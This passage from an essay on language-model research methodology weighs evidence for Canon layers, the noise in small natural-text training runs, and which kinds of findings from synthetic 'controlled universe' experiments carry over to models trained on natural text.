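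There is little outside evidence. The documentation of Forgather, a software project, reports a test on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that a language model wrote. In a model with 4 million parameters, Canon layers lowered the loss from 1.301 to 1.226 after one pass through the data. They also made training 22% slower, so a model without them could have processed about 28% more text in the same time. Removing positional encoding raised the loss by 5.0% without Canon layers but only 1.0% with them. This fits a finding from Part 4.1 that models with Canon layers rely much less on positional encoding to locate nearby tokens. The models were tiny and the text was synthetic, so the test shows little about large models trained on natural text.

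Allen-Zhu also reports that two much larger open models, Inkling and Marin 535B, now use similar layers. This suggests that other developers expect the layers to help, but it is not a controlled comparison.

### Noise in small runs

Defenders of controlled universes reply that the usual alternative, a small training run on natural text, is also a poor guide. In Part 4.1, changing the random seed moved scores on one test of extracting information from documents by up to 9 points, so a single run could not distinguish a real one-point improvement from random variation.

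Natural text also mixes skills together. A model that memorises quickly can have a low loss early in training and still reason poorly, so ranking designs by loss may favour the wrong one. Generated tasks can supply enough examples of each skill to show how designs differ on it, and they are cheap to repeat. Allen-Zhu estimates that one training run of an 8-billion-parameter model costs about $100,000, and that a run on a generated task costs 100 to 1,000 times less.

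This is a strong argument against trusting small runs on natural text, but a weaker one for trusting generated tasks. Repeating an experiment on a generated task reduces random error, but doesn't correct for a property of natural text that the task lacks and that would have changed the result. Researchers who accept the argument also risk dismissing every disappointing result as noise. Allen-Zhu needed larger runs to show that the earlier ones had missed a real gain. The larger runs used both more text and better text, and he acknowledges that he can't tell which change made the gain visible. Researchers could reduce the risk by estimating, before a run on natural text, the smallest effect it could detect.

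### Four kinds of claim

A result from a controlled universe can support at least four kinds of claim about models trained on natural text, and each needs different evidence.

**An existence proof** shows that something is possible. For example, Ye and colleagues showed that a transformer trained only to predict the next token can solve maths problems longer than any in its training data. One sound experiment is enough, even if the data is very unnatural. An existence proof can also refute a general claim, such as that transformers can never compare two stored facts without writing them down. But it doesn't show that a model trained on the web has the same ability.

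A finding about a **mechanism** explains how a model does something. To show that it carries over, researchers have to find the same mechanism in a model trained on natural text, disable it, and check that the model fails in the predicted way. Similar behaviour is weaker evidence, because different internal computations could produce it. For example, GPT-4 made the same two kinds of mistake on iGSM problems as small models did, but possibly for different reasons. Jumelet and Zuidema's part-of-speech probes suggest that even language-like data can lead a model to organise its layers differently from one trained on natural text.

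**A ranking of methods** is a claim that one design or kind of data works better than another. To show that it carries over, researchers need to repeat the comparison on natural text, with both methods well tuned, and find a difference larger than the noise. Canon layers mostly passed this test. Rankings of word orders did not, since Arzt and colleagues found that the easiest orders in artificial languages did not predict which natural languages transformers modelled best. An easy first step is to check that a ranking is stable within the controlled universe. The word-order ranking in their study changed with the amount of training data.

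**Numerical constants** are the least likely findings to carry over, because they can depend on every setting in the experiment. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, but only after about 1,000 exposures to each fact. The share of correct answers that Puduppully and colleagues found to have invalid traces depends partly on the small numbers in iGSM. Canon layers at least doubled reasoning depth on generated tasks, but raised average benchmark scores by less than 2 points. Researchers have to measure a constant again on natural text before using it there.

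A formula can be more useful than a constant if researchers can measure its inputs in the new setting. For example, Gu and colleagues' formula for how rare a fact can be and still be learned by a model uses the rate at which the loss on web text falls as models grow. Researchers can measure that rate on another corpus and test the formula's prediction there.
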